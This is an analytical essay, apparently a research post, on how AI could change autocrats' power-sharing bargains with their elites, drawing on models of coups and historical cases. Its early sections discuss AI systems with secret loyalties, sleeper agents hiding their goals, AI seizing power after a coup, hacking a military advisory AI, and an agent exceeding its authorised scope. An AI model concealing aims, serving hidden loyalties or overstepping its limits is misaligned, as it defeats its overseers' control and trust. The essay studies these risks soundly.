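AI systems can disobey for different reasons, with different political consequences. Suppose a ruler tells an AI agent to test the security of the interior ministry's network, and it breaks into the defence ministry's network too because this helps it finish the task. The agent has exceeded its authorised scope without taking sides between the ruler and his rivals. The incident would still worry him, since an agent that ignores one limit may ignore others, and the defence minister might take the break-in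 for the start of a purge. But it would reveal very little about whether the agent would refuse to attack a crowd or help a plotter. Perfect conduct in routine work wouldn't be good evidence of political loyalty either, because a system secretly loyal to someone else would have every reason to behave well until that person needed it.

Even a fully obedient system has to identify whom to obey. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but given no clear guidance for when the two conflict. In a democracy, a court could at least try to settle the dispute, but an autocracy has no independent authority to do so, and its ruler may not want one. If developers make the system obey whoever holds the office, it will also obey a plotter who seizes that office. Making it obey one named man protects him better, but the system may not recognise his successor.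 His allies would also have good reason to object, because they would have to defeat or reprogram the machines to remove him.

Machines would also fail differently from people, because copies of one system can all fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 officers independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order to shoot. Between 870 and 930 of them will almost certainly obey. If the ruler instead has 1,000 copies of one AI system, with a 10 percent chance that they all refuse and a 90 percent chance that they all obey, the average number obeying is still 900, but one time in ten he has no force at all. Forethought argues that sabotage poses a related risk, because an entire AI workforce can come from a few compromised systems, and shared software can give most of an army the same weaknesses. Mixing different systems reduces this risk but brings back the problem of getting several suppliers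 to cooperate.

The ruler could order an audit for secret loyalties. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a system has one, and the audit detects 70 percent of such systems and never flags a system without one. If the system passes, the chance that it has a secret loyalty falls to about 1.6 percent. If the audit detected only 10 percent, the chance would fall to about 4.5 percent. Forethought expects that future secret loyalties could be very hard to detect, though it concedes that detection will improve too. It also warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the developer they inspect, or too little access to its work. An autocrat can demand full access, but he still has to trust the auditors.

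### Loyalty without rewards or punishments

The bargains in earlier models depend on what an ally stands to gain or lose. Veitch argues that relying on such incentives leaves autocrats poorly prepared for autonomous AI. Authoritarian states are experienced in threatening people with prison, but they cannot put an AI agent on trial or frighten it into confessing, and it can copy itself or move elsewhere. It also cannot feel loyalty to the nation or the Party, so appeals to honour and sacrifice are useless. He concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it will also leave more of their citizens unemployed and disaffected.

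If AI systems do not respond to pay or threats, a ruler cannot manage them as he manages generals, but he may still be able to control them. He does not need to frighten a system if his engineers can retrain it, restrict its access or shut it down. His problem is knowing how it will behave, and for that he would have to rely on engineers and auditors. Because they do respond to money and threats, much of his old bargain with elites would continue with them.

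Machines might also be harder for plotters to win over. In Singh's account of coups, soldiers change sides when they expect others to do so. An AI system that followed only properly authorised orders would do so regardless of who seemed to be winning. But a false report or an order from someone who had captured the codes could still mislead it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that advises the whole army and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support, which persuades the humans to change sides.

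### Losing power to the AI

A ruler who replaces his human allies with AI systems may eventually lose power to those systems. Forethought considers the possibility that a coup leader uses AI that seems to obey him but secretly has its own aims. The coup might succeed only until the AI systems seized power themselves. Stix and colleagues describe a similar risk inside AI companies, where systems with hidden aims could help develop their successors and gain resources undetected.

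Davidson told AXRP that this danger would deter autocrats from relying on AI only if they knew about it. A president who knew that his AI was unreliable would be unwise to give it an army. If he wrongly believed that it was loyal, he could use it to stage a coup and remove the people who might have stopped him, and the AI could then replace him. Better methods for making AI do what people want would prevent the AI's takeover but not the president's. Ambitious leaders might even be more willing to attempt a coup if everyone knew that such methods worked.

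The old allies lose their influence in either case. They would also be the people best placed to notice that something was wrong. Officers who still commanded human soldiers could act against machines that disobeyed, and technicians with an independent off-switch could shut the machines down. A ruler who removes everyone who could use the machines against him may lose this protection. A cautious ruler might keep some human allies he no longer strictly needs, as insurance.

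How much this matters depends on whether advanced systems would develop and conceal aims of their own, and there is little direct evidence about that. Forethought cites experiments in which researchers deliberately built AI "sleeper agents" that hid their goals until they had an opportunity to act on them. These experiments show that concealment is possible, but they don't show that a system would acquire a goal nobody intended. A ruler worried about his near future has more reason to fear that a system is secretly loyal to another person, because people have always wanted to overthrow autocrats.

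## What the inner circle can do before it is replaced

Generals and ministers who expect AI to take over their work next year still control their troops and offices. They may stage a coup while they can, even against a ruler who treats them well and would much rather pay them than fight them. They have little reason to believe his promises of future pay, because he can break them once he no longer needs their cooperation.

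### When a ruler cannot pay enough

Robert Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes two sides that divide an income every year. Either can fight for all of it, but fighting destroys part of the income, so both would do better to agree on a division. They can commit to how they divide this year's income but not next year's. A side that is losing strength would get more by fighting now than by fighting later. The other side would like to compensate it, but can credibly offer only this year's income and whatever the weakened side will still be able to demand next year. If that is worth less to the declining side than fighting today, it fights, even though each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

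Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same problem in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. In a model by Acemoglu and James Robinson, for example, a poor majority governs, and a rich elite finds a coup worthwhile only during a recession. The majority would like to buy the elite off with several years of low taxes. But the elite expects taxes to rise again once the recession ends and the threat of a coup has passed, so it seizes power while it can. An elite that faces automation may have even more reason to act, because its opportunity might never return.

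An example with invented numbers, not Powell's, shows how fast a ruler could replace his allies without provoking a coup. A country yields an income of 1 every year. Both sides value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole stream of income is worth 10. A coup destroys 20 percent of this, leaving 8 for the winner and nothing for the loser. If a coup by the allies has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, it is worth 2.4 to them.

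The ruler can offer them at most this year's income of 1. Next year he will pay them only what a coup would then be worth, which is 8p if its chance of success is now p. Discounted by a year, that is 7.2p. The allies stay loyal only if

1 + 7.2p ≥ 2.4,

so p must be at least about 19 percent. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys the whole of the current year's income, the same numbers give 18 percent.

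| Allies' chance of a successful coup next year (30% now) | Payment that keeps them loyal this year | Can the ruler afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 25% | 0.60 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.96 | Barely |
| 10% | 1.68 | No |
| 0% | 2.40 | No |

Replacing these allies all at once provokes a coup, but a ruler who controls the pace can avoid one by paying them. If he pays them his entire income for two years and 62 percent of it in the third, their chance of a successful coup can fall from 30 percent to 19, then to 8 and then to zero, and they never gain by rebelling. These payments are worth 2.4 in total, the same as the coup was worth to them. The ruler keeps the other 7.6, whereas he could expect only 5.6 if his allies rebelled. Stronger allies take longer to replace, and he needs five years if their coup would succeed half the time.

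*Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) models a government that chooses how fast to disarm an armed opposition. Whether the government can avoid fighting depends on how much extra economic activity disarmament would bring. If it would bring little, the government buys the opposition off and eliminates it as fast as it peacefully can.

In the example, too, a future AI boom makes peace harder to keep. If income is 1 this year but 2 in every later year, the ruler has no more to pay with now, but control of the state is worth almost twice as much. For peace to hold, the allies' chance next year must stay at about 25 percent or more. A recession that halves a single year's income has the same effect, so a crisis would be a bad time for a ruler to automate to save money.

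Reserves help the ruler because replacing his allies at once would require paying them 2.4 times his income in the first year. Powell mentions borrowing and foreign aid as ways to offer more than a year's income, and an oil state could use its savings. The allies would still need to put the money where he could not take it back.

Weak allies cannot stop the ruler from replacing them. If their coup has at most a 12.5 percent chance of success, it is worth no more than a year's income, so the ruler can make one generous payment and replace them the next year. Sudden automation is therefore most dangerous for rulers with strong allies.

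In the example, the ruler has all the bargaining power because his allies can only accept or reject his offers. Under Powell's more general condition, which allows any kind of bargaining, a fight is certain only when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace, which here is 2. If the ruler would still have to fight to remove his allies next year, they could hold out for that 2, which is worth 1.8 today. With this year's income, that comes to 2.8, more than a coup is worth. They could not hold out for the 2 if machines let the ruler dismiss them without a fight.

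Powell also concedes that such large shifts may seem implausible, because a side that is losing strength can often compensate by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical evidence comes from American states, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to reverse. He thinks this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak, and says the causes of rapid shifts are much less clear there. AI could be one such cause, since generals cannot easily hire enough soldiers to offset a system that obeys only the ruler. A foreign supplier that sided with the ruler could have a similar effect, though both points are conjecture.

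### Secrecy and mistaken beliefs

A ruler may prefer to hide how much his AI systems can do. Allies who expect to stay as strong as they are accept 0.24, and find out a year later that they can no longer threaten him. But allies who know that rulers can do this will suspect honest ones too. If they see a chance s that a secret system will leave them powerless next year, the payment that keeps them loyal is

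0.24 + 2.16s.

If the inner circle sees a 20 percent chance that the ruler has a secret AI system to replace them, the price of preventing a coup is 0.67. Above about 35 percent, the price exceeds his whole income, so he faces a coup even if no such system exists. He cannot prove his honesty by paying more, because a ruler with a secret system would also willingly give up a year's income to gain the time he needs.

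Allies can also overestimate or underestimate the technology. If they believe a vendor's exaggerated claims, they may rebel against a ruler whose new system could never have replaced them. If they expect the system to reduce their chance only from 30 to 25 percent, they will accept 0.60, and may learn too late that it reduced the chance to zero. Both mistakes seem likely because the technology changes so quickly.

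Mistaken beliefs may matter more in coups than in the civil wars Powell has in mind. He prefers to explain long conflicts by commitment problems because a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and by then each side must know how strong the other is. A coup is usually over within days, which leaves little time to learn this. Powell himself accepts that uncertainty may play an important part in how fighting starts.

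### Why strong allies often do nothing

Many rulers have taken power away from their allies without provoking a coup. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) is about why some ruling coalitions that can resist a dictator who seizes power at their expense may still resist only weakly.

One reason is that the allies are not a single actor, as the example assumed. In his work on cohesion, Kaire estimates how well elites in 204 autocracies could act together, using the formula

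collective action = power-sharing + cohesion × power-sharing.

Cohesion here depends on how many distinct interests the regime contains. If power and cohesion both ran from 0 to 1, allies with 0.6 power and no cohesion would score 0.6, while allies with 0.35 power and complete cohesion would score 0.7. The second group would be more dangerous to the ruler despite holding less power.

Kaire explains why divided allies struggle to unite. The weaker factions expect the stronger ones to betray them after a coup, so siding with the ruler is safer. The stronger factions don't rely on the weaker ones because they know the ruler can win them over for little in return. In Uzbekistan, ethnic conflicts inside the ruling coalition left its members too distrustful to unite when the leader eroded power-sharing. Miguel de la Madrid, a former Mexican president, recalled that his power kept growing after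 the regime admitted new political forces, because the old guard saw that he had other options. Kaire also cites research by Sudduth suggesting that rulers set parts of the military against one another when elites are already disunited and therefore least able to object.

Even united allies may stay passive if each hopes to keep his post. Suppose ten allies each receive 0.05 a year, and a joint coup would have a 30 percent chance of success. Each ally's share, a tenth of the coup's value, would be worth 0.24. If all ten expect to lose their posts next year, loyalty is worth only this year's 0.05, so they rebel. If the ruler will keep five of them permanently and nobody knows which five, loyalty is worth about 0.28 to each, and nobody rebels. Believing he has a 42 percent chance of keeping his post is enough to keep an ally loyal. The ruler may therefore plan to keep only two, provided that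 all ten think they are among his favourites. Once he announces the names, those who stay have a reason to defend him against those who must go.

Purges are usually selective too. In *Frenemies*, Cuttner (2021) finds that most dictators have moved against one or two people at a time, though she also mentions Saddam Hussein's mass arrests of party and government colleagues in July 1979. In her model, removing a strong rival brings the ruler more power than removing a weak one, but is more likely to fail. A ruler who is weak compared with his two rivals attacks the weaker one if they are close in strength. If the gap between them is large, he attacks the stronger one, because removing the weaker one would bring him too little power to justify the attempt.

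In Cuttner's model, a ruler sometimes attempts more purges when his allies band together for protection, because he gains more from defeating two rivals at once than from defeating one. Allies who fear replacement may therefore be wise not to show unity openly until they are ready to act.

Cuttner also finds that purges are poor evidence of a ruler's strength. When the outcome of a fight is very uncertain, a weak ruler may risk a purge, while a strong one avoids it to protect his advantage. If AI surveillance made the outcomes of purges more predictable, strong rulers might attempt more of them and weak rulers fewer. This is an inference from her model, which does not include AI.

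A ruler can also reward one ally for helping him remove another, although this makes the helper harder to remove later. The helper may know that he is next. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three agents who share the spoils of office. Two may unite against the third even though they foresee that they will then fight each other. In the coalition model by Acemoglu and his co-authors, such foresight often keeps people from joining an alliance, but fights in Polborn and Polborn's model have uncertain outcomes, so an agent who joins the first fight may also win the second. In other cases, two agents fight while the third stays out. A ruler who automates one ministry at a time might therefore find a general who will help him replace the police chief, and other ministers who will stay out of it.

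### How earlier rulers made their promises credible

Allies may have less reason to rebel if the ruler gives them a guarantee he cannot easily withdraw. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) summarises the economist Roger Myerson's argument that forums where a ruler's supporters meet, such as courts and parliaments, make his promises credible because they enable others to punish him. Kaire, who also draws on Myerson, adds that frequent informal meetings out of the ruler's hearing let allies learn what the others really think, and that members of the same institution share an interest in defending it. A ruler who cheats one courtier in front of the rest then risks losing the support of all of them. If AI let him listen to every private conversation at court, the court would protect his allies much less.

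A political party can provide a different kind of guarantee. In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008), a potential rival chooses whether to build a secret organisation or work within the regime. If he stays loyal, he remains weak and the dictator has no reason to give him anything, so he has an incentive to become dangerous. Paying a rival who is already strong does not work either, because he can take the money and rebel anyway. The earlier example avoids this problem only by assuming that allies who accept a year's payment do not rebel that year.

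Magaloni's solution is for the dictator to let a party control appointments. A loyal member then has a chance n of receiving offices that become more valuable as his career advances. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an office is worth 0.2 next year and 5 percent more each year after that. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, it is worth about 3.3 today. If conspiring would bring the member at most 1, he stays loyal when n is 50 percent, because loyalty is then worth about 1.6. The promise is credible only if the party really controls appointments and members expect the party to last.

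Automation could weaken this guarantee without anyone attacking the party. If machines did the work of half the officials and the party had half as many posts to offer, n might fall to 25 percent. Loyalty would then be worth about 0.8, and the rival would do better to conspire. The party could keep paying people to fill the unneeded posts, but the ruler would have little reason to accept the expense.

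Magaloni finds that party autocracies lasted longer than military ones between 1950 and 2000, as her theory predicts. But Kaire cites Meng's finding that parties a dictator has created and still controls give elites much less power. This fits her view that institutions constrain a leader only if they give other elites access to the state. Kaire also cites Meng as saying that dictators share more power when they face a cohesive elite. Divided allies, who most need a guarantee, are therefore the least likely to get one.

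Regimes founded by rebels seem unusually good at keeping power-sharing bargains. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that rebel regimes broke down less often than other autocracies and had fewer coups. They argue that a rebel leader has to delegate control to his commanders during a long war to help him win battles, and that the years they spend fighting together make later promises between them credible. Rebel regimes were also more likely to appoint a defence minister, usually a senior figure from the rebellion.

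These regimes also replaced the old state army with their own, which could explain some of the difference in coups. Luo interprets the findings differently, suggesting that shared experience helps rulers and commanders avoid mutual suspicion. If either Luo or Meng and Paine are right, a rebel leader who won his war mainly with autonomous weapons might lack the relationships that made earlier rebel regimes stable. He would have delegated less, and his commanders would have had fewer chances to learn whether they could trust him.

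Luo's own model has no court or party. It explains why a ruler who has a chance to gain more power might stop voluntarily. The ruler's power is his probability of defeating the opposition in a fight, and it cannot rise above a physical limit that depends on things like military technology and geography. When the physical limit is intermediate, the two sides can settle on a lower, "permissible" limit. The ruler gains power up to that point and then stops, because he knows the opposition will fight if he goes beyond it.

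No such agreement is possible if the physical limit is extremely high, as it would be if AI made the ruler almost certain to win any fight. Over some range, though, a higher limit can make the ruler easier to restrain, because an opposition with more to fear is more willing to punish him. Luo also finds that the two sides may fail to reach an available agreement merely because each suspects the other. Talking helps reduce suspicion but makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to restraint.

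### Shared control of AI as a guarantee

A ruler could try to reassure his allies by sharing control of the AI systems that threaten them. No autocrat is known to have done this, and the models above do not cover it, so everything here about shared control is conjecture. The table compares three possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | What allies would gain | What they would have to check | How the ruler could get round it |
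|---|---|---|---|
| Joint authorisation, where some orders need the allies' approval | A veto over using the system against them | That the system enforces the rule after every update | Build a second system without the rule |
| Separate systems for the ruler, the army and the police | Force of their own | That neither the ruler nor the supplier has hidden access | Give his own system better upgrades |
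| Shared audit by experts whom the allies choose | Early warning | That the experts see every system | Hide a system or bribe the experts |

Separate systems come closest to the guarantee that commanders had in rebel regimes, because each ally keeps the means to fight. In the earlier example, the ruler must leave his allies at least a 19 percent chance of a successful coup next year, and an army with its own machines might keep that chance. But it could also use those machines in a coup at any time, so the ruler would be giving up much of what he wanted from automation.

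Joint authorisation lets the ruler keep a single force, but how well it protects his allies depends on the voting rule. If a majority of allies can approve an arrest, he can buy that majority and remove the others one at a time, as in a selective purge. If every ally has to agree, each can protect himself without trusting anyone else, but a general who is plotting a coup can also veto his own arrest. A compromise would be to require unanimity only for orders against members of the inner circle and let an independent panel decide when to exclude the accused from the vote, though an autocracy would have trouble finding such a panel.

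In any of these arrangements, the allies need to know that the ruler has no other system. Their engineers can test the system he shows them, but not one he hides. Large data centres and chip orders are hard to conceal, but a small system that controls only the palace guard might not be. The ruler could invite foreign auditors, who would be independent of both sides, but that would expose the weaknesses of his security forces to another country.

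Even an imperfect audit could prevent a coup based on a mistaken suspicion. If the allies see a 40 percent chance that the ruler has a secret system, he cannot afford to keep them loyal. If experts who would detect 70 percent of such systems find nothing, the chance falls to about 17 percent, and a payment of 0.60 is enough. An audit that would detect only a fifth of such systems would be barely enough, and the ruler would have to hand over almost his entire income. An honest ruler therefore has good reason to accept an audit, and his allies may treat a refusal as a warning. He might still refuse because he fears that the experts would pass what they learned to plotters.

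Audit findings are of little use to allies who can no longer punish the ruler, so the experts would need access while the system was still being developed. Joint authorisation also depends on the allies' ability to punish the ruler, who could otherwise remove the rule from the software. A clear limit would help the allies act together. A ban on autonomous weapons in the capital, for example, is much easier to enforce than a promise to use AI responsibly, because every officer can see when the ruler has broken it.

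Whether a ruler accepts shared control depends largely on how likely he is to get away with replacing his allies in secret. With the numbers used earlier, he gives up 0.24 a year under a permanent guarantee that leaves his allies as strong as they are, so he keeps 7.6 in total. If he replaces them in secret and succeeds, he keeps 9.76. If they find out in time and rebel, he can expect 5.6. He is better off offering the guarantee unless the secret plan has more than about a 48 percent chance of success.

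As a third option, the ruler can buy out his allies gradually and openly. This also leaves him with 7.6 and the allies with the same 2.4, and afterwards he no longer has to worry about them. A ruler who can control the pace of automation may therefore prefer to pay his allies to leave. He has more reason to share control if AI improves in jumps that he cannot spread over several years, or if he still needs his allies for work that machines do badly.

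## Evidence from rulers who gained power independent of their allies

No autocrat has yet replaced his inner circle with AI, but many have gained income or armed force that their allies did not supply. Oil revenue can fund a government without help from landowners and merchants, and a foreign patron can send money, weapons or troops. If the earlier models are right, rulers with such resources should share less power. The evidence mostly supports this, though it is weakest on whether these rulers abolish existing institutions.

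### Exports, patrons and legislatures

Boix and Svolik tested their model on legislatures, which they consider strong institutions that a dictator may find harder to manipulate than weaker ones. They could not directly measure the power of a ruler's allies, so they used two indirect measures of the ruler's independence. The first is export concentration, an index that is close to 0 for a country with many exports and 1 for a country with a single export. They reason that a government can easily control an economy with one export and can then pay subordinates to do what allies would otherwise do. The second is the Cold War, when many dictators received money and arms from a superpower.

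The data cover dictatorships from 1950 to 1999, with 1,918 to 3,539 yearly observations depending on the variables included. The table shows the working-paper version's estimates of the chance that a typical dictatorship would create an elected legislature, or close an existing one, in a given year.

| Export concentration | Creates one, 1950–1990 | Creates one, 1991–1999 | Closes one, 1950–1990 | Closes one, 1991–1999 |
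|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.1% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 7.6% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

At the Cold War rates, a dictatorship with diversified exports (0.2) has about a 75 percent chance of creating a legislature within ten years, compared with 31 percent for one with a single export.

AI raises the question of whether a ruler who grows stronger will abandon an existing bargain. Closures of legislatures bear on this question, but the results for them are less clear. Dictators with concentrated exports closed legislatures somewhat more often, but the difference is not statistically significant. The drop in closures after the Cold War is significant in three of the four versions of the model. Boix and Svolik also found no significant link between legislatures and oil, measured as whether oil made up at least a third of exports. This result fits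 poorly with the theory, because oil is the most obvious source of income that a ruler can control without allies.

Both indirect measures have problems. A ruler who already dominates his allies may keep the economy dependent on one product so that no rival can grow rich from another. The end of the Cold War affected every country at once, including those that never had a patron, and Western governments also began to press dictators to hold elections. The increase in legislatures after 1990 could therefore reflect foreign pressure rather than weaker rulers.

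### Legislatures and coups

Boix and Svolik also examined how leaders lost office between 1945 and 2001. Coups account for 58 percent of departures in dictatorships without a legislature and 20 percent in those with one. Leaders with a legislature lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for those without. In an analysis of 522 leaders and 152 coups that controls for income, growth, type of regime and other factors, having a legislature is associated with a roughly eightfold lower risk of a coup. It has no significant relationship with a leader's risk of dying of natural causes, which is reassuring because a legislature should not affect that risk.

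The eightfold figure probably overstates a legislature's effect. Rulers may allow one because they already feel safe, and may close it when they expect a coup. Dictators who came to power in a coup were also much more likely to close an existing legislature. Boix and Svolik get a similar result when they control for how the leader took power, but doing so reduces the sample to 318 leaders and 90 coups. They also acknowledge that their data only roughly measure whether anyone follows a legislature's formal rules.

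### Stalin and the founding of Mexico's ruling party

After the purges of 1936 to 1938, Stalin's allies could no longer remove him, and the Politburo's rules no longer bound him. According to Boix and Svolik, he decided when his chosen associates met and what they discussed, and the meetings often took place late at night with no record.

Boix and Svolik argue that Stalin's excess of power caused this, and cite two later episodes as evidence. During the Second World War, his associates regained some independence in running their parts of the government. As soon as the war ended, he attacked them personally to restore his dominance. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was declining and he was often away from Moscow, the others met without him about 40 times a year, with fixed membership, agendas and committees.

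The war is especially relevant to AI because Stalin, who already controlled the Party and the police, still had to give up some power when he needed other people's competence. AI systems that could organise supplies and plan operations might spare a future ruler that concession. But two episodes in one country are limited evidence. Historians also judge Stalin's power partly by how he treated the Politburo, so his power and its effect on that treatment are not easy to measure separately.

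Mexico developed in the opposite direction. In its first four decades after independence in 1821, it had more than 50 presidents. After the dictator Porfirio Díaz fell in 1911, revolutionary generals fought a civil war, and in 1923 half the army joined a revolt over the presidential succession. After an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, the leading general, nobody was strong enough to seize power easily. Plutarco Calles barred the top generals from running for president and in 1929 founded the party that became the PRI. About a quarter of the army rebelled, but he easily defeated them, and no further army revolt followed.

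By 1934 the party had rules for choosing leaders and filling offices. Presidents chose their cabinets and successors but had to respect the interests of the party bureaucracy, its allies in the labour movement and politicians in the states. Each president also left office after six years, so none could build a permanent base. This fits Boix and Svolik's view that power-sharing needs a rough balance of power among those who share it. The balance was far from perfect, since Calles dominated Mexican politics from behind the scenes until Lázaro Cárdenas exiled him in 1936. Economic growth became steadier after 1930, which may also have helped the party survive.

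### Foreign patrons and coup prevention

Foreign support can replace much of what allies supply, but it does not always make a ruler safer. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, compiled data on every autocracy with a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. Only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of regime collapse. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with longer survival. Casey said in a later interview (Democracy Paradox, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*, 2024) that foreign-backed dictatorships as a whole lasted only slightly longer than others, and that the Soviet clients accounted for the entire difference.

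He attributes the difference to coups. The Soviet Union imposed effective coup prevention on its clients, while Western patrons left theirs vulnerable to their own armies. In the Soviet model, the Party placed political officers in the army, and a separate security service watched the commanders. Better weapons without such controls may only worsen the guardianship dilemma.

This result suggests that more force alone does not make a ruler safe. A general with AI-guided weapons resembles the commander of a Western-armed force. An AI system that monitors officers would instead do part of the work of Soviet-style political officers. It would have to detect rare plotters, which is difficult, but it would not need thousands of trusted party members inside the army.

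The comparison has a selection problem, because Moscow did not choose its clients at random. Many were communist regimes with disciplined parties, and some had come to power through violent revolutions, which tend to produce durable regimes. Soviet troops were also stationed in several Eastern European countries. Western governments, meanwhile, may have supported rulers who were already in trouble, which could hide a real benefit of that support. Still, regimes outside the Soviet bloc have used similar methods. Lit Hub's *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War for the Next Great Power Rivalry* describes how Iran's revolutionary government built two new forces, the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij militia, and set up an organisation to monitor the regular army's loyalty.

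A patron can also turn against its client. The United States encouraged the generals who overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam in 1963. Soviet troops killed Hafizullah Amin, the communist ruler of Afghanistan, in 1979. Most of Moscow's European clients later fell within months once it would no longer use force to save them. These rulers had depended less on their own generals because they relied on Moscow.

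### Oil income

Oil-rich autocracies tend to be more personalist. This may be because oil lets a leader buy support without building institutions, or because personalist leaders choose to extract more oil, since a more diverse economy could strengthen their rivals. *Oil income and the personalization of autocratic politics* (Fails 2020) compares these explanations and finds that increases in autocracies' oil income are associated with later increases in personalism.

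The order of events supports the first explanation, but it does not rule out a third factor that caused both. A ruler has little control over world oil prices, so a rise in oil income caused by higher prices is better evidence than one that followed his own decision to drill more.

Fails's result on oil differs from Boix and Svolik's, perhaps because they measure different things. A ruler can take over appointments and the police while leaving a legislature open. Personalism would then rise without any change in Boix and Svolik's data. The same could happen under AI, and a researcher who counted only parliaments and councils would miss it.

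Estimates of whether oil prevents regimes from collapsing depend partly on how researchers handle missing data. Many autocracies do not publish reliable figures, and one study that linked oil and gas income to democratisation filled the gaps with zeros, which treats a government that hides its oil accounts as if it had no oil. *How oil income and missing hydrocarbon rents data influence autocratic survival* shows that this biases the estimates. The paper instead uses multiple imputation, which estimates each missing figure several times from the other data, and the link to democratisation disappears. It finds that oil and gas income makes a new dictatorship less likely to replace the existing one.

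This result matters for elite bargains because the groups that set up new dictatorships are usually officers, parties or armed movements. Oil revenue may protect a regime by paying for a larger military and buying loyalty, although it also gives rivals more reason to seize power. But a regime can survive even when its ruler loses power, so its safety from rival groups does not show that he is safe from his own allies.

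### How leaders become personalist

Geddes, Wright and Frantz measure personalism as a matter of degree, which can change from year to year under the same leader. For autocracies between 1946 and 2010, they ask whether the dictator

- decides appointments to high office by personal loyalty;
- created a new support party after taking power;
- chooses the members of the party's executive committee;
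- faces a committee that merely approves his decisions, or has none;
- personally controls the security services;
- promotes officers for loyalty or group membership;
- has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself;
- purges officers without a fair trial.

They do not simply add up the answers, because some are stronger signs of personal power than others. They use an item-response model, which researchers also use to score exams. If a regime's level of personalism is θ, the chance of a "yes" on question *j* is

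1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)]),

where bⱼ is higher for rarer signs and aⱼ is higher for questions that distinguish better between regimes. For a question with a = 2 and b = 1, the chance is 12 percent when θ is 0 and 88 percent when θ is 2. They then rescale the estimates of θ to run from 0 to 1.

A new dictator usually starts as one leader among several. In Geddes and colleagues' account, he gains most when the group that brought him to power is divided, because he can bargain with each faction separately. Controlling appointments makes careers depend on him, and controlling the security service lets him watch and arrest colleagues who might resist. He can also fill the party leadership with followers or create a new party to balance the army. These steps need not come in a fixed order.

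Saddam Hussein gained control of Iraq's security services during the 1970s, while he was deputy to President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr. In the same period, oil nationalisation and rising prices gave the state far more money. When Saddam took the presidency in 1979, he was able to have the police arrest senior party colleagues before they could organise against him. The oil money may have made this easier.

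The eight questions were designed for regimes run by people. If an AI system under the president's control did the work of the interior ministry, the answer to the question about the security services would probably be "yes". But if a ruler secretly gained access to the army's systems, his score might not change, because the officers, the party committee and the formal chain of command would look the same. A future measure would be more useful if it also covered who can authorise and update the systems.

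### What happens to personalist rulers and their regimes

Personal control often helps a leader stay in office, because fewer people can remove him. It is hard to tell how much it helps, since a ruler who lasts longer also has more time to gain control. But Geddes's 1999 survey, *What Do We Know about Democratization after Twenty Years?*, found that single-party regimes lasted longest, at about 23 years on average, compared with about 15 for personalist regimes and about nine for military ones. Magaloni argues that parties keep members loyal by offering them careers, which may explain why single-party regimes last longer.

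Personalist regimes are also more likely to end violently and less likely to become democracies. A ruler who has jailed rivals and lost every independent ally has nobody who can guarantee his safety if he resigns, so he may keep fighting long after his position is hopeless.

International conflict follows a similar pattern. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks found that personalist rulers start more conflicts than civilian party regimes in which elites can punish the leader. They also do worse in the wars they start and are less likely to lose office after a defeat. Part of the difference may be that aggressive people are more likely to seek personal power. Poor advice is another likely cause, as in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

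Saddam's case shows that the damage done by personal rule can force a leader to give up some control. He invaded Iran in 1980 and, after serious defeats in 1986, gave professional officers more freedom to plan and fight. Their performance improved, and after the war he moved against some of the most successful. Like Stalin, he shared power when he needed competence and took it back once the emergency had passed. If AI supplied good military planning, a ruler might avoid such defeats without giving officers more freedom.

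Succession is less disastrous than the theory suggests. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime survived in 92 percent of the 79 cases in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. This figure covers all types of autocracy, and highly personalist regimes probably have more trouble. But even after Stalin's death, the ruling group re-established collective leadership within the existing regime, helped by the rules it had developed in his absence. When its members suspected in 1957 that Khrushchev was preparing to eliminate some of them, they could still try to remove him, though they failed.

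A ruler who governed through AI might leave behind no group able to govern after the ruler's death. Stalin's associates had run ministries for years and knew how to work together. If AI had run the ministries instead, his death could have led to a dispute over who held the authorisation codes, with nobody experienced enough to govern while it lasted. This is conjecture, and an AI administration that kept working under any successor could instead make the transition easier.

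### How far the comparison with AI goes

Oil and foreign support replaced only part of what allies contributed, and other people then gained leverage over the ruler. The last row of the table is conjecture.

| Resource | What it can replace | What the ruler still needs | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Taxes from landowners and business | Soldiers, officials and information | Oil managers and workers, foreign buyers |
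| Western patron | Part of the state's money and weapons | Officers who will not use the weapons against him | The patron and the officers it arms |
| Soviet patron | The same, and part of the work of controlling the army | Party officials and administrators | The patron, political officers and secret police |
| New guard force | Protection by the regular army | Someone to command and pay it | The guard's commanders |
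| AI | Possibly some of the work of all these people | Physical upkeep, chips, and recognition by any humans who still hold force | People who train, update and authorise the systems |

The shah of Iran had oil and a powerful American patron. In late 1978 oil workers went on strike and nearly stopped exports. The shah left the country in January 1979, and in February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral. Despite his money and weapons, he had still depended on workers to produce the oil and soldiers to use the weapons. The Revolutionary Guards then protected the new government from the old army but grew into a political and economic power of their own.

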